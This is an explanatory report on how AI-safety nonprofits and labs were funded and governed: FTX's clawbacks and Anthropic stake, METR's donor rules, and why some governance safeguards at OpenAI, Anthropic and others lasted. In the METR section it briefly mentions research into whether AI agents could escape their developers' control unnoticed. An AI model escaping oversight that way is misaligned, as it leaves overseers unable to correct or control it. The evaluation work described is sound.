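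The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research nonprofit, had received $1.25 million from FTX. In 2022 ARC also housed the team that became METR. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the whole amount aside. By 2024 it had returned the grant, minus legal and administrative expenses. ARC called this an easy decision because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters willing to replace it. Open Philanthropy may have been one of them. Its *Alignment Research Center* lists a $1.25 million grant in November 2022, the month FTX failed, though the matching amount could be a coincidence.

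Effective Ventures paid back $26,786,503, all that its British and American charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Its projects included the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, published in late 2023, explains that part of the repayment came from other donors, who knew its purpose and agreed. These donors in effect paid for the losses of FTX's creditors. The law firm Mintz interviewed dozens of people for Effective Ventures and found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud.

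The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that in October 2023 FTX asked the bankruptcy court to make the center hand over records of the payments and any contracts. It is unclear how much, if anything, the center repaid.

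Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, had spent almost all of its FTX grants by the time FTX failed. Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, had legally received much of the money. FTX sued both organizations in May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* reports that FTX sought about $5 million, including a $1 million deposit on the venue. Lightcone's director, Oliver Habryka, replied that no FTX money had gone into the purchase itself. Before the lawsuit, Lightcone had offered FTX a large part of its remaining assets, and FTX had refused.

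FTX also complained that CFAR had ignored its messages for months in 2023. Habryka had been looking for a lawyer, and the lawyers he interviewed told him not to answer yet. He later thought this advice was probably a mistake. He also asked Lightcone's two biggest funders for money to settle with FTX. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

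ARC and Effective Ventures could repay in full because they still had the money or had donors who would supply it. An organization that had quickly done the work FTX paid for was in a much worse position. ARC acknowledged in its statement that the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started.

The threat of new lawsuits largely ended in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the estate does not appear to have extended its two-year deadline for suing, so grantees it had not sued were probably safe unless they had signed an agreement to suspend the deadline.

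### FTX's shares in Anthropic

FTX's most successful investment related to AI safety was its $500 million stake in Anthropic, which amounted to 13.56 percent of the company, according to *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Kantrowitz, 2025). Amodei told Kantrowitz that Bankman-Fried seemed a good fit as an investor because he believed in AI's potential and cared about safety. But Amodei had seen enough warning signs to keep him off the board and give him nonvoting shares. Bankman-Fried had less say over the company than the investors in Anthropic's first round, although he invested about four times as much as all of them combined.

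Making the shares non-voting turned out to be a sensible precaution. After November 2022, they were held by a bankruptcy estate that had to raise money for creditors. If they had carried votes, the estate could have voted the shares itself or sold them to someone with no interest in Anthropic's mission. Anthropic lost a wealthy supporter in the bankruptcy, but because the shares had no votes, control of the company was not affected.

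By February 2024, later funding rounds had reduced the stake to 7.84 percent. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* estimated its value at about $1.4 billion, based on Anthropic's latest reported valuation. The estate sold the shares in two stages. The first brought in $884 million, which Fortune (2025) gives as the price of the whole stake. Two months later, crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* reported the sale of the last 15 million shares at $30 each, mostly to investment firms and hedge funds. The two sales brought in about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

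The estate had good reason to sell, because FTX's customers had waited more than a year for their money. But the shares would have been worth far more when Anthropic listed in November 2026, when 1 percent of the company was worth about $14 billion at the offer price. If FTX had been an honest business, this investment alone could have made Bankman-Fried the world's largest funder of AI safety.

The Anthropic stake also slightly eased the pressure on the charities. The American Bankruptcy Institute carried a report that the rising value of the stake and of cryptocurrencies had made it less urgent for the estate to claw back money. By early 2024, FTX expected to pay all its customers and creditors in full. ARC had said it might reconsider returning its grant if that happened, but it returned the money anyway. The estate still sued CFAR and Lightcone that May.

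### What the nonprofits changed

Effective Ventures made the clearest changes. By the end of 2023 it had reorganized how its two charities worked together, rewritten its main policies, hired more in-house lawyers, and begun to check donors more rigorously. These were reasonable steps, though stricter donor checks might not have caught Bankman-Fried, who also deceived professional investors with much more money at stake.

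Effective Ventures also announced a plan to turn all its projects into independent organizations, with their own leaders, staff and boards, over the next one to two years. The plan addressed a weakness of sharing a sponsor. If one project takes money that later has to be returned, the sponsor owes it, and all the sponsor's other projects may suffer. Donors to 80,000 Hours, for example, could reasonably have worried that their gifts would go to FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures assured them that this would not happen.

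By late 2024, Lightcone had become a registered charity, so new donors no longer had to give through CFAR, but it had not built up a reserve. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, it asked the public for about $3 million for the next 12 months and disclosed that it had around $200,000 in the bank, enough for about 24 days at that rate. MIRI, by contrast, could live on its reserve for years. Most of Lightcone's past funders could no longer support it or expected to give less, for reasons that it said had little to do with the quality of its work. Losing FTX had mainly made Lightcone more dependent on the few funders who were left.

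### METR and its donors

METR began as ARC's evaluation team and became a separate nonprofit in late 2023. It studies whether AI agents could do dangerous things, such as escape their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice in time. The separation gave METR its own finances and donor relationships. It also let ARC's theoretical researchers continue their work without following the rules on outside money that an evaluator needs.

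In October 2024 METR received its first large grant from an institution. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) explains that the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organizer TED, had raised about $38 million for a joint programme by METR and RAND, including about $17 million for METR. The Audacious Project's donors support many causes, so METR had found substantial money outside the small group of funders that had paid for most AI safety work.

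METR now names more than a dozen supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. The list of supporters does not name Open Philanthropy or its successor, Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others". In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave METR's former parent, ARC, two grants totalling $1.5 million, the larger one spread over two years. METR therefore seems to depend much less on Open Philanthropy than ARC did. But the list gives no amounts, so it does not show how badly METR would suffer if it lost its biggest donor.

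METR's rules on money from AI companies have become stricter. It has never accepted payment from them, but at first it was willing to take donations from their employees, including those at companies it assessed. In a fundraising appeal in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes said that senior decision-makers could not give and that employees' donations had to make up less than half of METR's funding.

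METR currently cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, according to its *Why donate?* page. Without the words "or at the direction of", employees could get around the rule by giving through donor-advised funds. METR takes most donations through a website that passes them on in batches without restrictions, so METR probably has to rely partly on donors to follow the rule.

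The rule is expensive because AI company employees are among the people most likely to understand METR's work and to be able to afford a large gift. METR needs researchers who understand the newest models well enough to question the companies' own safety arguments, and Barnes complained that the companies were offering such people "skyrocketing" pay. But METR's reports are useful only if readers trust them, and a critic could ask whether an employee's donation had influenced METR even if it hadn't.

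METR still depends on AI companies for access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with it on pilot assessments and given it free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. If a company disliked a report and stopped cooperating, METR would keep its donors but know less about that company's models. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure is probably the best it can do, because only governments can force a company to give an evaluator access.

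Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI and runs a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath, has made a different choice and works for companies whose models it measures. Its *Support us* page lists Google DeepMind among its clients and collaborators, and in 2026 Epoch tested DeepMind's mathematics system on FrontierMath. Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, which suggests that the companies pay for the larger ones. Epoch is more open than METR about amounts, and discloses, for instance, that a single donor gave it $100,000 through a donor-advised fund in March 2023. It may also have less need of a strict rule, because others can check a mathematics score more easily than a judgment about whether a company could lose control of its agents.

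### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

One of METR's supporters, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, tries to limit any one person's influence over its grants. Several recommenders read the applications, discuss them, and each estimate how much good an additional dollar would do at every organization. A computer program combines these estimates into a proposed set of grants. The method favours an organization that one recommender strongly supports over one that everybody mildly likes.

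As a simplified example, suppose Tallinn provides $10 million and trusts four recommenders equally, so each effectively directs $2.5 million. One thinks highly of a small group that studies an unpopular question, and the other three would give it nothing. A committee deciding by majority vote would reject the group, but here it could receive up to $2.5 million. An applicant therefore doesn't need to please Tallinn or guess what most of the recommenders think.

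The method shares some of the advantages of the Future Fund's regranting, and its main weakness, which is reliance on one donor. Tallinn still decides how much money to provide and how much weight each recommender gets, and if he lost his fortune or his interest, all the recommenders would run out of money at once. The method protects nonprofits from one donor's mistakes of judgment, but they still need other donors in case his money disappears.

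### When the money comes from AI companies

The largest new fortunes available for AI safety come from the companies that the safety organizations are supposed to check. The OpenAI Foundation already makes some AI safety grants. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away shares that were worth about $112 billion at the offer price. If they spent 1 percent of that on AI safety over ten years, that would be about $112 million a year, more than five times what the Future Fund had given to AI projects by June 2022. Anthropic's other employees could add much more. These are pledges, and the donors may prefer to spend most of the money on health or poverty.

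Some grantmakers have also moved to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, had joined Anthropic by early 2025, according to Fortune. He knows the safety organizations well and could give his new colleagues good advice on where to donate. But a nonprofit hoping for their donations might hesitate to publish a harsh assessment of Anthropic.

METR's rule clearly excludes gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff while they work there. It is less clear about several other sources:

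- A grant from the OpenAI Foundation might not count as one made "at the direction of" an employee, since Altman is the only employee on its board. But the Foundation shares most of its directors with the company and owns mainly OpenAI shares, so accepting its money would raise much the same doubts.
- The published wording does not mention former employees, who may own shares worth many millions after they leave.
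- A pooled fund collects money from many donors and lets its managers choose the grants. METR accepts money from such funds, including one run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. If an Anthropic employee gives to a pooled fund without naming a recipient, the employee has not directed anything to METR. However, if most of a fund's money came from Anthropic's staff, its managers might hesitate to support Anthropic's critics.
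- The rule covers employees and says nothing about investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, as well as Tallinn's fund. Both men invested in Anthropic's first round.

The last of these is the hardest to avoid. Dustin Moskovitz also invested in that round, so an evaluator that refused money from everyone who had ever owned part of an AI company would have to turn away three of the most important donors in its field. Investors have less influence over an evaluator than employees do, because they do not have to defend the company's decisions at work, and Tallinn has publicly criticized the AI companies he backed. But a damaging report could reduce the value of any shares they have kept. METR could publish how much each large donor gave and ask donors to disclose their holdings in AI companies, which would let readers judge the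 conflict without METR having to give up the money.

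## Why some safeguards lasted and others did not

Funders, founders and regulators have all tried to hold AI organizations to a purpose, with very different results. Nine of the main attempts, in order of date, were:

| Arrangement | Who obtained it | Legal form | Who could enforce it | Was it used? | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board (2014) | DeepMind's founders | Reported contract with Google | DeepMind, which Google owned | One known meeting | No public sign of it |
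| Musk's terms for his gifts to OpenAI (from 2016) | Musk, by his own account | Gifts without a written agreement | Musk, in one judge's view | Musk sued in 2024 | He lost because he sued too late |
| Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI (2017) | Open Philanthropy | Board seat that came with a grant | Only OpenAI's own board | Karnofsky served until 2021 | Gone |
| Grants to the Future of Humanity Institute (2017–2018) | The institute | Unrestricted gifts through Oxford | Nobody, for want of terms | A request for more autonomy failed | The institute closed in 2024 |
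| Nonprofit control of OpenAI's business (2019) | OpenAI's founders | Charity in charge of a company | The charity's directors and attorneys general | Directors dismissed Altman, then took him back | Survives through Class N stock |
| OpenAI's profit caps (2019) | OpenAI's nonprofit | Partnership terms | The nonprofit's board | Profits never reached them | OpenAI abolished them in 2025 |
| Early investors' veto at Anthropic (2021) | First-round investors | Separate vote in the company's certificate | The investors themselves | No known use | Apparently ended with the listing |
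| Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023) | Anthropic's founders | Purpose trust with a special share | Anthropic and large shareholders | It has elected directors | Can elect four of seven directors |
| Conditions on OpenAI (2025) | California and Delaware | Memorandum and conditional non-objection | Both attorneys general | The safety committee has asked for delays | In force |

Three of the nine clearly remain in force: the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, Anthropic's Trust and the two states' conditions. Founders or public officials created all three. The rights that donors and outside investors sought for themselves have lapsed, failed in court or apparently ended. (Musk was both a donor and a founder. He helped to create OpenAI's nonprofit but kept no special right over it.)

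### Why donors trusted nonprofits

The still best-known explanation of why nonprofits exist, which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed in 1980, is that people often pay for things they cannot check, a problem he called "contract failure". *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of a donor to famine relief in a foreign country, who never sees whether the food arrives. A company could deliver less food and pay the savings to its owners. A nonprofit is not allowed to distribute its profit, so its managers have less reason to cheat.

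He also applied the idea to customers, such as hospital patients and parents choosing a college. Ellman objected in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) that donors and customers have different needs and that contract failure explains only the donors' choice. Hwang and Lund add that nonprofits control successful breweries and furniture makers, whose customers can easily judge what they are buying. Neither criticism matters much for AI safety, where the early funders were mostly donors and had an extreme version of the problem, since nobody can observe whether a research paper has made human extinction less likely.

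But the ban on distributing profit protects donors against only one kind of disappointment. In 2012 Karnofsky mainly criticized the Singularity Institute's arguments and competence, which the ban does nothing to improve. And in 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and nearly all its technology into a subsidiary that could pay profit to investors. The ban still applied to the nonprofit, but the subsidiary now owned most of the work that donors had paid for.

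### Investors had the money

Lévesque argues that AI companies tend to favour financial interests because they need capital. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) explains how investors can get what they want without extra votes. Venture capitalists usually invest in stages, so a start-up has to return to them as its cash runs out. If they refuse to invest again, other investors take it as a bad sign.

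Weiss uses a simple example to show why even a well-meaning board may give in. Suppose a safety feature would raise a product's net value to society by 10. An investor threatens to shut the company down unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the company closes, the product's value is zero. The board chooses whatever is best for society:

| Value without the feature | Value with it | Board's choice if left alone | Board's choice under threat | Loss to society |
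|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without it (5) | 10 |

The board never releases a harmful product. It gives in to investors only when the product is worth having even without the feature, which is also when society loses most. A board can therefore give in and still be sincere. Only a board that refused all risk could ignore investors' threats, and it would also block products that do more good than harm.

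OpenAI faced this kind of pressure in a deal with the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to ProMarket, SoftBank could cut its $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. OpenAI finished in October and abolished the profit caps. But when it announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control, Altman said SoftBank was still committed to the full amount, so SoftBank, at least, was apparently willing to accept a charity that appointed the directors.

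This explanation fits Anthropic less well. Anthropic needed more capital than almost any company in history, yet its public shareholders have very little say, and Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes. Investors who badly want to own part of a company will accept weak rights. The Future of Humanity Institute closed even though it had no investors and plenty of unspent money.

Weiss also doubts that profit caps do much for safety. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to a start-up's technology or to sell it computing power, and a cap on dividends does not limit those benefits. Capped investors may even be less willing to give up profit now for safety, because they gain less if the company does very well later. If he is right, the end of OpenAI's caps probably hurt the nonprofit's finances more than public safety.

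### Staff owned shares

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. A bidder that plans to drop a company's costly commitment offers a high price for the company. Each small shareholder sells, knowing that their own decision will not change the outcome. If a board fears such a bid, it drops the commitment first.

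*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against ordinary shareholders but overlooked a greater threat from their employees and suppliers. These groups, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", also own shares, and the companies can't work without them.

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 fits this account well. Fried and Reiter report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that 700 of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They had a great deal to lose, as a sale of employees' shares was in doubt after Altman's dismissal. The sale went ahead in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The employees may have had other reasons, such as loyalty to Altman.

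OpenAI's employees apparently did not resist when the nonprofit's safety committee twice asked for a delay, even though they still owned shares. Owning shares evidently does not make staff oppose every use of the nonprofit's power. A short delay does them little harm, whereas in 2023 they thought they might lose the company.

The Harvard chapter suggests paying employees in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record. But such awards typically pay out after three years, and the harm from a piece of research might not appear for decades. Whoever measured safety would also have great influence over everyone's pay, and according to the chapter, an outside body like Anthropic's Trust would be the most trustworthy judge. Another proposal is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. The company could use the cash to pay people without giving them shares,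 but it would have to find investors willing to lose money when it met those goals.

### Founders were hard to replace

A founder's reputation, expertise and contacts may be worth as much to a start-up as its investors' money. Weiss argues that a founder's threat to leave can therefore be as powerful as an investor's threat to stop funding. Altman had no legal right to return to OpenAI in 2023, but he was back within four days. As chief executive, he also has a formal role in safety decisions. Stokel-Walker notes that under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for dangerous models, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although the safety committee can halt the release. Anthropic's founders went further and secured their power through the company's shares.

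Other founders had much less power. Musk co-founded OpenAI and was its largest donor in 2017, but his co-founders rejected his terms. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for independence and did not get it. Nick Bostrom could not keep his institute open at Oxford.

The outcomes seem to have depended on whether the staff would follow the founder and whether someone else would pay them. Altman had both within days, thanks to Microsoft's offer. Musk had money, but he could not persuade Brockman and Sutskever to work under him. Many of DeepMind's researchers were loyal to Hassabis, but few companies besides Google could afford to run a laboratory of that size. Bostrom's team could have left Oxford but chose to stay.

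### Nobody had both the right and a reason to enforce the promise

Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita has written about AI companies' governance since Altman's dismissal. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes his conclusion that "no corporate planner has come up with" a watertight way to prevent amoral drift. He thought the best hope was to make safety profitable.

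*Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (Tallarita, 2024) argues that insulating a board from investors is not enough, because the board may also stray from the mission. Someone outside needs both the power to hold the board to its promises and a good reason to do so. Tallarita compares this to James Madison's principle that the ambitions of rival officials should keep one another in check. He finds little outside enforcement of this kind in American nonprofit law because he considers attorneys general too busy to provide it.

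DeepMind's ethics board supports Tallarita's argument, since Google owned its only likely enforcer. OpenAI's restructuring counts against it, because the attorneys general of two states acted. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year. But few charities are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or attract so much publicity, so Tallarita's doubts probably still apply to a research institute with a budget of $5 million.

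Musk had a motive to sue and, in the trial judge's view, the right to do so, but someone willing to enforce a safeguard also has to notice the breach and act in time.

Fried and Reiter worry that people appointed to protect a mission may do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes.

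Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's crisis as a similar failure, because it nearly wiped out the investors, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. They expect Anthropic to avoid this because a large majority of shareholders can end the Trust, which should make its trustees cautious. Their warning is reasonable, but it rests on two episodes, only one of which involved AI. They also wrote before Anthropic went public. Since then, the trustees have had more reason to fear the founders than outside investors.

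Listing on a stock exchange may create other enforcers. In *Coming Soon*, a summary of the November report, Lévesque (2026) expects listing to weaken companies' incentives to put their missions first, but also to open the way for shareholder activism and claims under securities law. A listed company has to disclose much more, and investors can sue if it misleads them. However, they usually sue to recover losses, so most would have little reason to sue over a broken safety promise that raised profits.

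### The terms were vague, or nobody wrote them down

Tallarita cites the phrase "when applicable" in OpenAI's founding promise as an example of a vague term. Musk's terms were even weaker because he never put them in a gift agreement.

A donor could write more precise terms. Tallarita suggests a ban on selling or licensing technology to for-profit companies, or on giving executives stock options. But he doubts that contracts alone would be enough. Nobody can specify in advance which chief executive to hire or when to dismiss one, and a company bound by too many rules could not compete.

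Precise wording was not enough to make some promises last. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and OpenAI dropped its profit caps, though both were fairly specific. California's memorandum with OpenAI does not define "safety and security", but it is still in force because OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent.

The durable arrangements therefore seem to be those that the company's managers cannot change alone, which also helps explain why the Trust has lasted. The early investors' veto at Anthropic is a partial exception, because it ended even though managers could not remove it on their own. A veto is useful only while its holders want to use it, and the investors may have agreed to give it up, since they stood to make a great deal of money from the listing.

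### xAI and the legal form

Musk's AI company, xAI, is a useful comparison because it did not begin with charitable donations. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, in April. Its stated purpose was to have a positive impact on society and the environment. Nevada law required it to publish a yearly report on its public impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

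xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024, three months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI still described itself as a benefit corporation in court filings from November 2024 to at least May 2025, and the change did not become public until August 2025.

Anthropic has kept its status as a Delaware PBC for more than five years, including through a stock market listing, while xAI dropped its PBC status. The form alone therefore can't explain the difference. Anthropic's founders chose the form as part of a larger plan and later added the Trust. Unlike OpenAI, xAI faced no charitable claim from a donor or attorney general that it would have had to settle before changing its status. It is unclear why xAI made the change, so the case is poor evidence that investors forced it.

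Weiss thinks the PBC form adds little even where it survives. Directors of an ordinary company may already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will help shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Few investors have much experience with the form. Weiss cites a study that found 707 investments in Delaware PBCs from 2013 to 2019, when venture capitalists made about 50,000 investments in total.

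Foundations that own companies have a longer record. Hwang and Lund count roughly 1,400 of them in Denmark, where they account for 5 to 10 percent of economic activity. According to the Harvard chapter, research suggests that such companies resist commercial pressure better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers, and that they also do well when those directors think of themselves as owners. The OpenAI Foundation has little separation because it shares most of its directors with the company. Anthropic's trustees are separate, but their short terms and frequent departures make it harder for them to think of themselves as owners.

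### How far the evidence goes

Weiss declines to judge OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures by their results, because two companies are too few to separate the effects of structure from those of other differences. Nine arrangements are not much better, especially since five concern OpenAI. The explanations also overlap. In November 2023, Microsoft's money, the employees' shares and Altman's standing all favored his return, so nobody can tell whether one of them alone would have been enough.

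The best-documented organizations are unusual because they grew large or ended up in court. Tallinn invested in more than 100 start-ups, but the public knows much about his role in only a few. Some small company may have kept a promise to a worried investor and failed as a result. That case would be very informative, but few people would have heard of it.

Many of the important documents are secret, including DeepMind's agreement with Google, Anthropic's trust agreement, and the contract between the OpenAI Foundation and its company. Loops points to another, Anthropic's investors' rights agreement, which probably gives some powers to the director whom investors elected before the listing. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

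The surviving safeguards are also recent. The Trust has been able to elect a majority of Anthropic's board only since November 2024, and the states' conditions on OpenAI are just over a year old.

It is hard to say what would have happened without the donors. OpenAI might have turned to investors earlier, or its researchers might have stayed at Google. Anthropic's founders might have found other investors and created the Trust anyway. The early donors' largest effect may have been paying people to work on AI safety when hardly anyone else would, which did not require an enforceable right.
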